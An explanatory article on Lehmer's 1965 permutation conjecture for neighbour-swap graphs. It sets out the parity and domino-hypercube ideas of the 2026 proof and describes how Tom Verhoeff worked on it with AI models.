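# How Tom Verhoeff worked with AI to prove the 1965 neighbour-swap problem

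## The problem Lehmer posed in 1965 and what was known before 2026

The American mathematician D. H. Lehmer posed Lehmer's permutation conjecture in 1965. It is a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections, and concerns whether one can run through all the arrangements of a row of objects, some of which look alike, by swapping two neighbours at a time. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician and computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands, formulated a version of the conjecture in 2017 and proved it in *A proof of Lehmer's permutation conjecture for neighbor-swap graphs* (2026). The central ideas of the proof came from Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's AI model. The problem had occupied Verhoeff for decades, the news site IO+ reported in *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026).

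### Rows in which everyone is different

IO+ introduces the problem with dancers standing in a row. At each step, two neighbouring dancers swap places, and the aim is to show every arrangement exactly once. Three dancers, numbered 1, 2 and 3, can do this in the order 123, 132, 312, 321, 231, 213. Swapping the first two dancers then brings the row back to 123.

A fourth dancer can join by walking through the row. Starting from 1234, dancer 4 moves left one place at a time, which gives 1243, 1423 and 4123. Dancer 4 then waits at the left end while the other three make the next move on their own list, from 123 to 132, giving 4132. Then 4 walks back to the right, through 1432 and 1342 to 1324, and waits again. Six such walks of four arrangements each cover all 24, and the last arrangement, 2134, is one swap from the first. A fifth dancer can walk through the list for four the same way, and so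 on for a row of any length.

Programmers know this order as the Steinhaus–Johnson–Trotter algorithm, which Rosetta Code's *Permutations by swapping* describes as exchanging adjacent items. English change ringers, who ring a set of bells in every possible order, knew the idea in the 17th century. Swapping neighbours suited them because a heavy bell cannot easily jump several places from one round to the next. Sedgewick (1977) surveyed the ways of generating permutations by computer and gave adjacent exchanges their own section among the standard methods.

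The arrangements can be drawn as a graph, a network with one point for each arrangement and a line between two points whenever a single swap turns one arrangement into the other. For four different objects, the 24 points and their lines form the corners and edges of a truncated octahedron, a solid with eight hexagonal and six square faces, as Donald Knuth points out in a passage on the site InformIT. A route along the lines that visits every point exactly once is called a Hamiltonian path. If a line also joins its last point to its first, the route can be closed into a ring, called a Hamiltonian cycle. The walking-dancer recipe gives a Hamiltonian cycle for every row of three or more different objects.

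### What changes when some look alike

The dancers now wear colours, say two in green, two in blue and two in yellow, and dancers in the same colour are indistinguishable. With the colours written as digits, each arrangement of the row is a word, such as 001122 or 201201. The signature of a word lists how often each colour occurs, here (2,2,2), and each number in the list is the multiplicity of its colour. The order of the list doesn't matter, because renaming the colours doesn't change the problem. A neighbour swap exchanges two adjacent dancers in different colours (exchanging two in the same colour would leave the word unchanged). The neighbour-swap graph of a signature has a point for each word with that signature and a line between any two words that differ by one neighbour swap.

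Six different dancers have 6! = 720 arrangements, but with three colours of two dancers each, every word stands for 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 of them, which leaves 90 words. In general, a row of length *n* with multiplicities *k*₀, *k*₁, … has *n*! divided by *k*₀! · *k*₁! · … words. The old recipe can't be reused by ignoring which dancer is which, because the list of 720 arrangements would then include each of the 90 words eight times. A new route is needed, and for some signatures no such route exists.

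The smallest instructive case is (2,2), which has two objects of colour 0 and two of colour 1, giving six words. The second column of the table counts inversions, which are pairs of positions where a larger digit is to the left of a smaller one.

| Word | Inversions | Words one swap away |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 0 | 0101 |
| 0101 | 1 | 0011, 0110, 1001 |
| 0110 | 2 | 0101, 1010 |
| 1001 | 2 | 0101, 1010 |
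| 1010 | 3 | 0110, 1001, 1100 |
| 1100 | 4 | 1010 |

A neighbour swap reverses the order of one pair and leaves every other pair alone, so it changes the number of inversions by exactly one. Each step therefore changes whether that number is even or odd. A Hamiltonian path through the six words would have to alternate between words with an even number of inversions and words with an odd number, so it would need three of each. But four of the words (0011, 0110, 1001 and 1100) have an even number and only two have an odd number, so no such path exists.

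The table also shows where the trouble sits. The words 0101, 0110, 1010 and 1001 form a ring of four, and 0011 and 1100 hang off that ring as dead ends, each with a single neighbour. A walker on the ring can still reach them by taking one step out and one step back:

0101, **0011**, 0101, 0110, 1010, **1100**, 1010, 1001, 0101.

This walk of eight swaps visits all six words. Apart from returning to its starting word at the end, it repeats only 0101 and 1010, where the two detours start. Such a detour of one step out and one step back is called a spur. The word at its far end is the tip, and the word it leaves from is the base.

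### The surplus of even words

The case (2,2) has two more even words than odd ones, and two dead ends. This is an instance of a general count that explains which words a route has to treat specially.

The positions of a word are paired from the left, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, and each pair is called a domino. If the length is odd, the last position stays unpaired. A domino is a double if its two colours are equal and mixed if they differ. A stutter is a word in which every domino is a double. For example, 0011 and 1100 are stutters, and so is 22110, whose last 0 is unpaired. The word 0110 is not a stutter, because its dominoes, 01 and 10, are both mixed.

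For every signature, the number of even words minus the number of odd words equals the number of stutters. The proof pairs each word that is not a stutter with the word obtained by exchanging the two colours in its first mixed domino from the left. This exchange is a neighbour swap, so it changes the word's parity. The first mixed domino stays in the same place, so repeating the exchange restores the original word. In the example, 0101 pairs with 1001, and 0110 with 1010. Each pair contains one even and one odd word, so any surplus must come from the stutters. These are all even, because two doubles of different colours contribute four inversions or none, and a double and a single object at the end contribute two or none.

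One can count the stutters by shrinking each double to a single object. The stutters of (2,2,2) correspond to the arrangements of three different objects, so there are six, and the 90 words split into 48 even and 42 odd. If two or more colours have odd multiplicity, there are no stutters, because each of those colours would leave one object without a partner and a stutter can have only one such object.

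A path that alternates between even and odd words can have at most one more of one kind than the other, and a cycle must have equal numbers of both. Two stutters are therefore enough to rule out a Hamiltonian path. Ko proved the resulting condition in *Generation of Permutations of Multisets*, a 1986 master's thesis at the University of Victoria. It states that no Hamiltonian path exists if at least two colours occur more than once and at most one colour occurs an odd number of times. Ko notes that three groups had already found the obstruction independently for two colours. Ko's proof used a recurrence for the difference between the numbers of even and odd words. Frank Ruskey, Ko's supervisor, devised the neater method of swapping inside the first mixed domino, which Verhoeff credits to an article Ruskey published in 1992.

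Ko's condition covers almost every signature with at most one odd multiplicity. The only exceptions are rows of a single colour and signatures like (4,1), where one object of a different colour moves along a row of identical ones and the graph is a line.

### What Lehmer conjectured

Lehmer's paper, *Permutations by Adjacent Interchanges*, appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. For signatures without a Hamiltonian path, he proposed allowing walks with spurs. He conjectured that every neighbour-swap graph has a walk that visits each word exactly once, except for the bases of spurs, which it visits twice to reach a tip and return. Such a walk is now called a Lehmer path.

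Lehmer claimed only that some such walk exists. He did not say which words should be the tips or ask for as few spurs as possible. IO+ describes the detours as "predetermined", which fits the version Verhoeff formulated in 2017 better than Lehmer's.

The restriction to spurs makes the conjecture nontrivial. In any connected graph, a walk can visit every point if it may go back and forth freely. Lehmer's walk may retrace its steps only to visit a word right beside its route, and everywhere else it must move on to words it has not yet visited. It is not obvious that a large neighbour-swap graph has such a walk. The number of words grows very fast with the length of the row, and a route that looks good locally can leave out words that it cannot reach later.

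The question is exercise 53 of section 7.2.1.3 in Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, the standard multi-volume work on algorithms. Knuth rates his exercises from 0 to 50 and adds an M to the more mathematical ones. He rates this one M46, which puts it among the unsolved research problems. It still had that rating in the July 2026 digital release, which Verhoeff cites.

### Two colours, and signatures without stutters

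The first substantial progress came on rows with two colours. In 1984, Peter Eades, Michael Hickey and Ronald Read proved that a Hamiltonian path exists when both multiplicities are odd. Together with the parity obstruction, this result settles which two-colour signatures have such a path, apart from trivial cases such as a single object sliding along the row. Hough and Ruskey remark in *An Efficient Implementation of the Eades, Hickey, Read Adjacent Interchange Combination Generation* that the 1984 paper contained no explicit algorithm, and that a later implementation by Carkeet and Eades was inefficient and took exponential storage.

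Grzegorz Stachowiak went much further in 1992, showing that a Hamiltonian path exists for every signature with at least two odd multiplicities, whatever the number of colours. He proved this as a special case of a theorem about linear extensions of partial orders. If the objects of each colour are numbered from left to right, as the first 0, the second 0 and so on, then a word is a way of merging several queues into one row while keeping each queue in order. Such a merged row is a linear extension of a partial order.

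With three or more colours, his construction even yields a Hamiltonian cycle, except when the signature is (2*k*,1,1), an even number of one colour and one object each of two others. For those a path is the best one can do. Take (2,1,1), which has twelve words. This is a path through all of them:

1002, 1020, 1200, 2100, 2010, 2001, 0201, 0210, 0120, 0102, 0012, 0021.

Verhoeff gives a short argument that no such path closes into a cycle. In six of the twelve words the 1 stands before the 2, and in the other six it stands after. Only three swaps lead from one half to the other: 1200 to 2100, 0120 to 0210, and 0012 to 0021. In the first half, the words where one can cross (1200, 0120 and 0012) are all even. A Hamiltonian cycle would therefore pass through that half in separate stretches that each start and end at an even word, so each stretch would contain one more even word than odd. Replacing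 the 2 by a 1 in all six words of this half leaves the inversions unchanged and produces the words of (2,2), of which four are even and two odd. Since the half has two more even words than odd, the cycle would need two stretches and so four crossings, but only three exist. For larger *k*, the same argument shows that a cycle would need 2*k* + 2 crossings, but only 2*k* + 1 exist.

After 1992, the problem was solved for all signatures with two or more odd multiplicities, which have no stutters and need no spurs. The signatures for which Lehmer had introduced spurs remained open.

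### Verhoeff's version of 2017

Stachowiak's result does not show how to handle a surplus of even words. In 2017 Verhoeff proposed using all the stutters, and no other words, as the tips of the spurs.

The parity count gives good reason to expect this choice to work. Suppose a closed tour exists, consisting of a ring with spurs attached. The ring alternates between even and odd words, so it contains equally many of each. The whole surplus must therefore be at the tips of the spurs, and a closed tour needs at least as many spurs as there are stutters. Using the stutters as the tips meets this minimum exactly and leaves equal numbers of even and odd words for the ring.

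Every stutter with at least two colours has a neighbour that is not a stutter, reached by swapping across the boundary between two doubles of different colours, as from 0011 to 0101, or between the last double and the single object behind it. Two different stutters are always at least four swaps apart, because some pair of doubles stands in the opposite order in the two words, and each of the two objects in one double has to pass each of the two in the other. So no word has two stutters beside it, and no base has to carry two spurs. Adding a detour for each stutter therefore turns a Hamiltonian path or cycle through the words that are not stutters into a Lehmer path. For (2,2,2) the ring would have 90 − 6 = 84 words, and six detours of two steps each bring the tour to 96 steps, the figure in Verhoeff's drawing of six dancers in three colours, which IO+ printed.

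This turned Lehmer's question into a cleaner one with no spurs in it. The reformulated conjecture, as Verhoeff states it, is that the words that are not stutters have a Hamiltonian cycle for every signature with at least two colours, outside two exceptional families:

- signatures with exactly two colours of which at least one has odd multiplicity;
- the signatures (2*k*,1,1), in any order.

In both families there is a Hamiltonian path and no cycle. The family (2*k*,1,1) is the one Stachowiak had already singled out. For two colours the reason is simpler. A fully sorted word such as 00011 has only one neighbour, because only at the border between the colours are there two different objects side by side. If a multiplicity is odd, at least one of the two sorted words is not a stutter, and it is then a dead end that no ring can pass through. A path can start there, though. For (3,2), which has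 ten words, the following walk starts at 00011 and picks up the two stutters, 00110 and 11000, on the way:

00011, 00101, **00110**, 00101, 01001, 10001, 10010, 10100, **11000**, 10100, 01100, 01010.

Lehmer's original conjecture requires only a walk, which need not be closed, so a path satisfies it. In all other cases, the reformulated conjecture is stronger than his because it specifies the tips and requires a ring.

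In 2017, Verhoeff proved the two-colour case completely, showing that there is a cycle when both multiplicities are even and a path otherwise. For three or more colours, he proved only that the non-stutter words can always be divided among several cycles with no word in common, called a disjoint cycle cover.

The signature (2,2,2) shows how such a cover arises. We can sort its 84 words by their last domino. If a word ends in a double, say 00, the four positions in front hold two 1s and two 2s, and the words there that are not stutters form a ring of four, as in the example (2,2). That gives three rings of four words. If a word ends in two different colours, say 0 and 1, the positions in front hold one 0, one 1 and two 2s. This is the signature (2,1,1), which has twelve words and a Hamiltonian path through them. Following that path with 01 at the end of the row, swapping the last two objects,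 following the path back with 10 at the end, and swapping again gives a ring of 24 words. There is one such ring for each of the three pairs of colours. The six rings together contain 3 × 4 + 3 × 24 = 84 words, so they cover every word, but the conjecture requires a single ring.

### From many rings to one

Joining two rings is simple in principle. Suppose one ring has a step from *a* to *b*, the other has a step from *c* to *d*, and single swaps also connect *a* to *c* and *b* to *d*, so that the four words form a square. Replacing the steps *a*–*b* and *c*–*d* with *a*–*c* and *b*–*d* joins the two rings into one. Stachowiak had already used this method.

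This works only if both steps lie on the rings. In (2,2,2), the ring of words that end in 00 contains the step from 121200 to 211200. Swapping the fourth and fifth objects turns these into 121020 and 211020, which are also one swap apart, so the four words form a square. Both new words belong to the ring of words that end in 0 and 2 in either order. But whether that ring includes the step between them depends on the Hamiltonian path for (2,1,1) used to build it, and some of those paths avoid that step. With six rings, one can look for another square or choose another path. A proof for all signatures has to guarantee a suitable square at every join, even though often little is known about the rings except that they exist.

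The family of signatures (2*j*,2,1) had received separate attention because dividing its words by last colour runs into Stachowiak's exception. Removing the last colour from the words that end in the colour of multiplicity two leaves the signature (2*j*,1,1), which has no cycle. Verhoeff sketched a construction for this family in 2017 and attributed the result to E. J. van Duijnhoven's 2013 bachelor's project at TU/e.

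In December 2024 Max Opperman, a master's student at the same university, completed a thesis that set out to merge the rings of such covers in full generality. *Permutation generation by neighbor-swaps*, the page that accompanies his program code, describes the project as a proof of both Lehmer's conjecture and Verhoeff's. Verhoeff disagrees. He considers the treatment incomplete because the thesis joins some rings using steps it has not shown to be present. As an example, he cites a join where Opperman identifies the step he needs with a step that a later section of the thesis guarantees. The two steps differ because, once the last two colours are removed from the words concerned, the words of the needed step end in a colour of even multiplicity, while those of the guaranteed step end in a colour of odd multiplicity. The gap may be repairable, but as it stands the argument doesn't reach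 the conclusion.

At the start of 2026, the unsolved part of the problem consisted of signatures with three or more colours, at most one of which has odd multiplicity. Verhoeff prints complete cycles for the smallest of these, (2,2,1), whose ring has 28 words, and (2,2,2), whose ring has 84, and both cycles can be checked by hand. The difficulty was to find a single construction that covers all the infinitely many signatures of this kind. To Verhoeff's knowledge, nobody had published one in the refereed literature.

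## How the work went from March to September 2026

In the acknowledgements of his paper, Verhoeff recalls that in 2024 AI had seemed like a child at research-level mathematics. IO+ quotes him as saying that OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 was still making "very basic mistakes" in December 2025.

### A challenge in March

By Verhoeff's account, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in March 2026. That month, Anton Bakker challenged him to return to the old problem. "Software is done, and I bet mathematics as well," Bakker said. Verhoeff replied that he did not believe it one bit. Bakker's challenge led to the long proof, and a request he made half a year later led to the short one. Bakker is not an author of the paper, but Verhoeff thanks him for "hanging in with me".

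Recent events supported Bakker. *Claudes Cycles Final Version* (2026) describes how another open problem from Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* was solved in those same weeks. Knuth posed it in early February. On 27 February Claude Opus 4.6 made a discovery about it after 31 rounds of exploration over about an hour. In early March Ho Boon Suan, in Singapore, used OpenAI models on the part about even numbers, and one of the models, GPT-5.4 Pro, wrote a 14-page proof with no human editing.

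In his first experiment, in March, Verhoeff asked a model for a complete solution from scratch and got nothing useful. But the conversation surprised him. He describes a "mature discussion" of the problem and gives that as his reason for carrying on. The model could not solve the problem alone, but he judged that it could act as an advanced assistant, and he began using it as one.

Over the next half-year he used Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. He does not say what each contributed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that by 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, was using Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture, and that this work ended in a counterexample. Verhoeff also used Fable 5 but still found progress slow. The two tasks are hard to compare because one counterexample is enough to refute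 a conjecture, while Verhoeff needed a construction that works for infinitely many signatures.

In his acknowledgements, Verhoeff dates the appearance of Opus 4.7 to March, but in his remarks to IO+ he contrasts the poor state of things in December with May, when Opus 4.7 "demonstrated a mature understanding". IO+'s Dutch text, *Hoe deze wiskundige AI zag uitgroeien van knecht tot grootmeester* (2026), also gives May, so the month is not a translation error. The two dates can both be right if the work began in March and Verhoeff had seen enough by May to judge the model. The March start looks secure, because he also told IO+ that the failed first attempt was in March, and counting back the paper's "half a year" from September gives the same month.

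The release date of Opus 4.7 is less certain, and it matters mainly for identifying the model that failed in March. If Opus 4.7 came out later in the spring, Verhoeff must have used an older model for that first attempt.

### The long proof

The project first tried to merge the rings of a disjoint cycle cover where one class of words borders another, much as Opperman had. This approach is weak because the steps needed for a merge may not lie on the rings.

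The project then reversed the order, dividing the words by their last colours and choosing the steps that would join the resulting blocks before building a ring through those steps in each block. Verhoeff describes this method in a few lines and gives no worked example, but a small signature shows what such a method requires.

The signature (4,2,2) has 420 words, of which 12 are stutters, so the ring must contain 408. Of these, 204 end in 0, 102 end in 1 and 102 end in 2. Suppose each of the three blocks already has a ring of its own. Swapping the last two objects of a word can lead from one block to another, and one possible join between the first two blocks uses this square:

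00012210, 00102210, 00102201, 00012201.

The words 00012210, 00102210, 00102201 and 00012201 are each one swap from the next, and the last is one swap from the first. The first two end in 0 and the other two end in 1. To join the rings here, the ring of 204 words must contain the step between 00012210 and 00102210, and the ring of 102 words must contain the step between 00102201 and 00012201. So one now has to prove that the smaller signatures have rings containing prescribed steps, not just that they have rings.

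This stronger requirement also applies to shorter rows. Removing the final 0 from the first block leaves words of signature (3,2,2), whose ring must now contain the step from 0001221 to 0010221. Dividing these words by last colour too puts the prescribed step among those that end in 1, and removing that 1 leaves a step from 000122 to 001022 in the signature (3,1,2). Two of those multiplicities are odd, so Stachowiak's 1992 theorem guarantees a ring, but it doesn't specify which steps the ring takes. This approach therefore needs either a stronger version of the theorem or a way of choosing the steps that avoids the problem.

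Each further join adds steps to the list, and all the steps must be compatible. A ring uses only two of the lines at each word, so no word can have three prescribed steps. The prescribed steps must not close into a smaller ring, and no join can use a step that another removes. The possible choices depend on how many colours there are, which multiplicities are large and which one, if any, is odd. A proof of this kind can easily grow into the large case analysis that Verhoeff reports.

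Short rows cause a separate difficulty because they leave few choices. In (2,2), for example, the ring of four words is the only one possible. When a general recipe fails for this reason, a proof can use a finite certificate, an explicit object that a reader or a program can check completely, such as a ring written out word by word. The long route needed several finite certificates "of considerable size". The short proof needs only two explicit rings, of 28 and 84 words, and both fit on a page.

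Verhoeff gives another hint about the long proof when he sums up the short one: "No availability hypothesis, counting condition, or finite search remains on the route". The word "remains" suggests that the earlier route depended on all three. In a proof that prescribes steps, these would plausibly be assumptions that a suitable step is available at each join, counts showing there are enough such steps, and computer searches for the small signatures.

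The long proof was complete after about six months. It was then almost 200 pages of what Verhoeff calls dense mathematics (press reports give about 150). A version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, ran to more than 100,000 lines. Verhoeff says the two "came together", so he had a proof of the open case before Opus 5.5 arrived.

Verhoeff did not publish the long proof. The paper uses nothing from it, and the accompanying files do not include the programs written for it. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the long proof and have only Verhoeff's word that it exists and is complete. Lehmer's conjecture is still proved, because the short proof does not depend on the long one. But outsiders cannot verify the claim that Verhoeff and his AI assistants had already solved the problem together.

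### A different question in September

Then Opus 5.5 came out and, according to Verhoeff's acknowledgements, Bakker asked it for a simple proof from scratch. IO+ and the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant, in its 8 October report *TU/e-wiskundige lost zestig jaar oud probleem op met AI* (2026), say that Verhoeff asked it himself. Verhoeff's version deserves more weight because he was there and he thanks Bakker specifically for this. The two news reports are not independent sources, since IO+ based its text on a TU/e press release and Omroep Brabant also cites the university.

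In the paper's section on how the proof came about, Verhoeff says the new assignment asked for a proof that was both short and elegant. It also called for an analysis of recurring failures and a search through representations that nobody in the project had tried. A representation is a way of describing the words that brings out some structure in them. The long route relied on describing a word as a row from which one removes colours at the end. The blocks are then smaller versions of the same problem, which is convenient for induction, but joining them requires controlling the rings inside them.

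The model may not have started entirely "from scratch". According to IO+, it did not receive the long proof as a starting point, but its assignment included studying failure patterns and surveying untried representations, which requires some knowledge of failed attempts and of what people have tried. Either the model received information about the earlier attempts, or it produced failures of its own and studied those. It is also possible that Bakker's request and the longer assignment were separate prompts. Verhoeff does not say. The safest reading is that Opus 5.5 worked without the text of the long proof, but perhaps with lessons from the half year of work on it. The request for elegance also changed the direction of the work, which had previously aimed just to get a proof finished.

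The model proposed reading a word as a sequence of dominoes. Swaps inside the dominoes group the words into hypercubes (squares, cubes and their higher-dimensional counterparts), and a stutter forms a group by itself. Joining ready-made rings on these hypercubes already gave complete rings for some small signatures with only even multiplicities.

In hindsight, the ingredients had long been available. Ruskey and Verhoeff had both used dominoes, but only to count words and to identify the ones a ring has to leave out. Opus 5.5 used them to divide up all the words the ring has to visit.

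Verhoeff calls the contrast between "one idea about a representation" and months of case analysis the main methodological lesson of the project. The contrast is real, but by September Verhoeff already knew where the last-colour route led and how much work it took, and the assignment explicitly called for a different approach. The model was also new, and Verhoeff does not separate its effect from that of the new question.

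### From the first hours to the paper

Accounts differ on how much Opus 5.5 produced in the first few hours of the September work. Verhoeff writes in the acknowledgements that it came up with a simple proof "within a couple of hours". IO+ reports that it came up with two core ideas within a few hours, one for dividing the arrangements into blocks and one for connecting the blocks. The paper's account of the proof's origin fits IO+'s description better. In that account, the model first found the representation, which worked on small examples, and then developed it into theorems over several further rounds.

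Much work lay between those two stages. A construction that works on small signatures might fail on a larger one, so someone still had to show that the hypercubes can always be joined. The small examples also covered only signatures in which every multiplicity is even. Signatures with exactly one odd multiplicity, such as (2,2,1), needed a second theorem. The first few hours probably produced the central idea and encouraging tests, and perhaps a first outline of a proof.

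The later rounds were multi-agent work, meaning that several instances of an AI model worked on the proof, typically with different tasks. Verhoeff lists four activities: writing out the argument, independently recomputing every construction, adversarial red-teaming, and refereeing the reasoning by hand. Red-teaming aims to break the proof, for instance by finding a signature for which one of its claims is false. Verhoeff says that he supervised every session, but he does not give the number of agents or rounds, or say whether people shared in the refereeing.

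These checks catch different kinds of error. Recomputing small cases can expose a step that an argument assumes but the ring does not contain, which is the kind of gap Verhoeff found in Opperman's thesis. A program that builds the graph will also immediately detect when a proof wrongly treats two words as neighbours, even if the proof reads convincingly. But only finitely many signatures can be tried, so showing that a recipe works for every signature requires examining the reasoning.

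The idea for the proof may have come from the model alone, but turning it into a paper took repeated human checking. The paper derives the proof again in its own notation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model running on TU/e's supercomputer Spike-1, helped prepare the paper and wrote programs that carry out the constructions. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced the formal version in Lean. Verhoeff describes a cycle in which the AI produced output, people checked it, and a new question to the model led to more checking. He credits the computing power of Spike-1 with making this cycle fast enough to finish the proof.

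The paper is dated 30 September 2026. The re-examination of the problem also began in September, so the work from the new assignment to the finished manuscript took at most thirty days, compared with about six months for the long proof. Verhoeff posted the paper on arXiv as a preprint, released before peer review, and the first press report followed on 8 October.

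## The short proof when every colour occurs an even number of times

The short proof sorts signatures by how many of their multiplicities are odd. Signatures with no odd multiplicity, such as (4,2) and (2,2,2), come first, and the other new cases build on them. The signature (4,2) is small enough to work out completely. It has 15 words, three of which are stutters, so the ring must visit the other 12.

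### From words to hypercubes

The word 001001 splits into the dominoes 00|10|01. The first domino is a double and the other two are mixed. Swapping the two objects inside a mixed domino changes the word but not its skeleton, which is the list of what each domino contains, ignoring the order within each domino. Here the skeleton is a double 0 followed by two dominoes that each hold a 0 and a 1.

Four words share this skeleton, because each of the two mixed dominoes can stand in either order. The swaps inside the dominoes connect the four words in a ring. The double 0 can also be in the middle or at the end, so the 12 words fall into three squares:

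| Place of the double 00 | The four words, in the order of the ring |
|---|---|
| First domino | 000101, 000110, 001010, 001001 |
| Second domino | 010001, 010010, 100010, 100001 |
| Third domino | 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100 |

The three stutters, 000011, 001100 and 110000, have no mixed domino. No swap inside a domino changes them, so each is on its own.

The same division works for any signature. If a word has *r* mixed dominoes, 2^*r* words share its skeleton. A bit, 0 or 1, can record the order of each mixed domino, so a swap inside a mixed domino flips one bit. The graph of all bit strings of length *r*, with a line between strings that differ in one bit, is the hypercube of dimension *r*. For *r* = 2 it is a square, and for *r* = 3 it is an ordinary cube. A stutter has no mixed dominoes, so it forms a hypercube of dimension 0, which is a single point.

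The remaining neighbour swaps exchange two objects across a boundary between dominoes. Such a boundary swap always leads to another hypercube. If it turns *ab*|*cd* into *ac*|*bd*, with *b* and *c* different, the contents of the first domino change from *a* and *b* to *a* and *c*, so the skeleton changes. Every line of the neighbour-swap graph is therefore either an edge of one hypercube or a connection between two hypercubes.

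A hypercube of dimension 1 has only two words and one line between them, so it cannot contain a ring, but this case never arises when every colour occurs an even number of times. A double uses two objects of its colour, and a mixed domino uses one object of each of its two colours. Each colour must therefore appear in an even number of mixed dominoes. A word with exactly one mixed domino would break this rule for both colours in that domino. So every word that is not a stutter has at least two mixed dominoes, and its hypercube is a square or larger.

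For the signature (4,2,2), the words other than stutters form 30 squares, 24 cubes and 6 four-dimensional hypercubes of 16 words each. The ring contains all 408 of these words.

### The complete ring for (4,2)

Joining two rings requires a square of neighbour swaps with opposite sides on the two rings, and dominoes make such squares easy to find. A square comes from a mixed domino and a boundary elsewhere in the word with different colours on its two sides. The swap inside the domino and the swap across the boundary involve four different positions, so their order doesn't affect the result. The original word, the two words after one swap and the word after both form a square, which Verhoeff calls a stitch. Two opposite sides of the stitch lie in different hypercubes, and the other two connect those hypercubes. The domino stays mixed in all four words, so none of them is a stutter.

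Two stitches are enough for (4,2):

- 001001, 001010, 010010, 010001, which combines swaps in the last domino with swaps across the first boundary;
- 010010, 100010, 100100, 010100, which combines swaps in the first domino with swaps across the second boundary.

The first joins the top square of the table to the middle one, and the second joins the middle square to the bottom one. Each removes two steps inside squares and adds two boundary swaps. The result is this ring, whose last word is one swap from its first:

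001001, 000101, 000110, 001010, 010010, 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100, 100010, 100001, 010001.

The route visits all four words of the top square and enters the middle square at 010010. It then goes directly to the bottom square, visits the four words there, and returns to the middle square at 100010. It visits the remaining two words of the middle square, then crosses the first boundary again to return to its start.

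Both stitches contain 010010, but they don't conflict because they remove different steps. The first removes the step from 010010 to 010001, and the second removes the step from 010010 to 100010. These were the word's two connections inside the middle square, and two boundary swaps replace them.

It remains to attach the stutters. The only neighbour of 000011 is 000101, and the only neighbour of 110000 is 101000. The third stutter, 001100, can hang from 001010 or from 010100. With the first choice, the closed walk is as follows:

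001001, 000101, **000011**, 000101, 000110, 001010, **001100**, 001010, 010010, 010100, 011000, 101000, **110000**, 101000, 100100, 100010, 100001, 010001, 001001.

It has 12 + 3 · 2 = 18 steps, and no closed walk through all 15 words can have fewer, because nine of them are even.

### A ring that includes the required steps

For larger signatures, the same method needs many stitches. Joining the 60 hypercubes of (4,2,2) takes 59. The stitches must connect all the hypercubes without forming a closed loop, a pattern called a tree. The last stitch in a loop would act on two steps of a ring that is already complete, and could cut that ring in two.

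Lemma 8 in Verhoeff's paper gives two conditions under which a tree of stitches joins the rings of all the hypercubes into one. Every hypercube must have a ring that contains all the steps to be removed from it, and no two stitches may remove the same step. The stitches can then be made in any order. Each one connects two rings that are still separate, because the stitches form a tree, and the steps it removes are still present, because no earlier stitch has removed them.

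The long proof also needed rings through prescribed steps, but its blocks were much more complicated than hypercubes. All hypercubes of the same dimension have the same structure, and one can say exactly which steps a ring through them can include.

Lemma 17 does this for any hypercube of dimension at least 2. Each mixed domino is in one order in half of the hypercube's words and in the other order in the rest, and swapping it connects each word in one half to a word in the other. For any chosen mixed domino and any one step in another domino, the lemma guarantees a ring that contains that step and every step that swaps the chosen domino.

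For a square there is nothing to prove, because its only ring contains all four sides. In a larger hypercube, the mixed dominoes other than the chosen one form a hypercube of one dimension less, which has a ring through the prescribed step. The full route follows this smaller ring, with one swap of the chosen domino at every stop before moving on, so it visits each stop with the chosen domino in both orders. The number of stops is a power of two and therefore even, so after the full round the chosen domino is back in its original order and the route closes. The chosen domino's starting order determines its order at the prescribed step, so one of the two starting orders makes the route include that step.

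The smaller ring exists by the same lemma, applied one dimension down. For the domino in which the prescribed step takes place, the lemma gives a ring that contains every swap of that domino. Verhoeff calls the result a boustrophedon cycle, after the Greek word for the way an ox turns at the end of each furrow. It is related to the Gray code, a list of all bit strings in which each string differs from the previous one in one bit. In the standard Gray code, the bit that changes most often also flips at every other step. The lemma lets us prescribe one more step as well.

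The dancers' signature (2,2,2) shows why this freedom is worth having. Verhoeff's construction of 2017 could not guarantee that a ring used the step from 121020 to 211020, which one of the joins needed. In the short proof, this step belongs to a cube. The dominoes of its words hold 1 and 2, then 0 and 1, then 0 and 2. With the last domino as the chosen one, and the step from 121020 to 211020 as the prescribed one, the recipe gives this ring of eight:

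121002, 121020, 211020, 211002, 210102, 210120, 120120, 120102.

Every other step swaps the last domino, and the second step is the prescribed one, between 121020 and 211020. The proof guarantees that the ring contains this step, so the ring can now take in the square 121200, 211200, 212100, 122100. Inserting the square's words between 121020 and 211020 in the order 121200, 122100, 212100, 211200 makes a ring of 12 words.

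### Links that share no word

Choosing the stitches is the harder part of the proof. The choice starts from the rightmost mixed domino of a word, which is followed only by doubles. Words with the same two colours in that domino and the same doubles after it form a family. In (4,2), the eight words that end in a mixed domino form one family, with two squares. The four words that end in a mixed domino followed by 00 form another, with one square.

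The words in a family differ only in the order of the rightmost mixed domino and in the front, which is the part of the word before that domino. The fronts are all the words of a shorter signature. For each front, one step reverses the rightmost mixed domino and leaves the rest of the word unchanged. Verhoeff calls this step a rung. In the family of eight words just mentioned, the front 0010 has the rung from 001001 to 001010.

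Suppose a boundary swap turns one front into another, as it turns 0010 into 0100 in the example. Appending 01 and 10 to each front gives the four words of the first stitch for (4,2). So a link between two fronts gives a stitch between two hypercubes, and this stitch removes the rungs of the two fronts. Linking the hypercubes of the fronts in a tree is enough to connect all the hypercubes of a family.

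If two links had a front in common, both stitches would have to remove the same rung. For example, in the signature (4,2,2), the front 001202 leaves a 0 and a 1 to end the word. Swapping across its first boundary gives 010202, and swapping across its second gives 001022. If the tree used both links, each stitch would have to remove the rung from 00120201 to 00120210, which the ring contains only once. Therefore, no word may lie on two links.

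A front of four objects has only one boundary between dominoes, so it allows at most one boundary swap. The links of such fronts can't touch. The difficulty therefore doesn't arise for (4,2) or (2,2,2). It first appears with fronts of six objects, in rows of eight.

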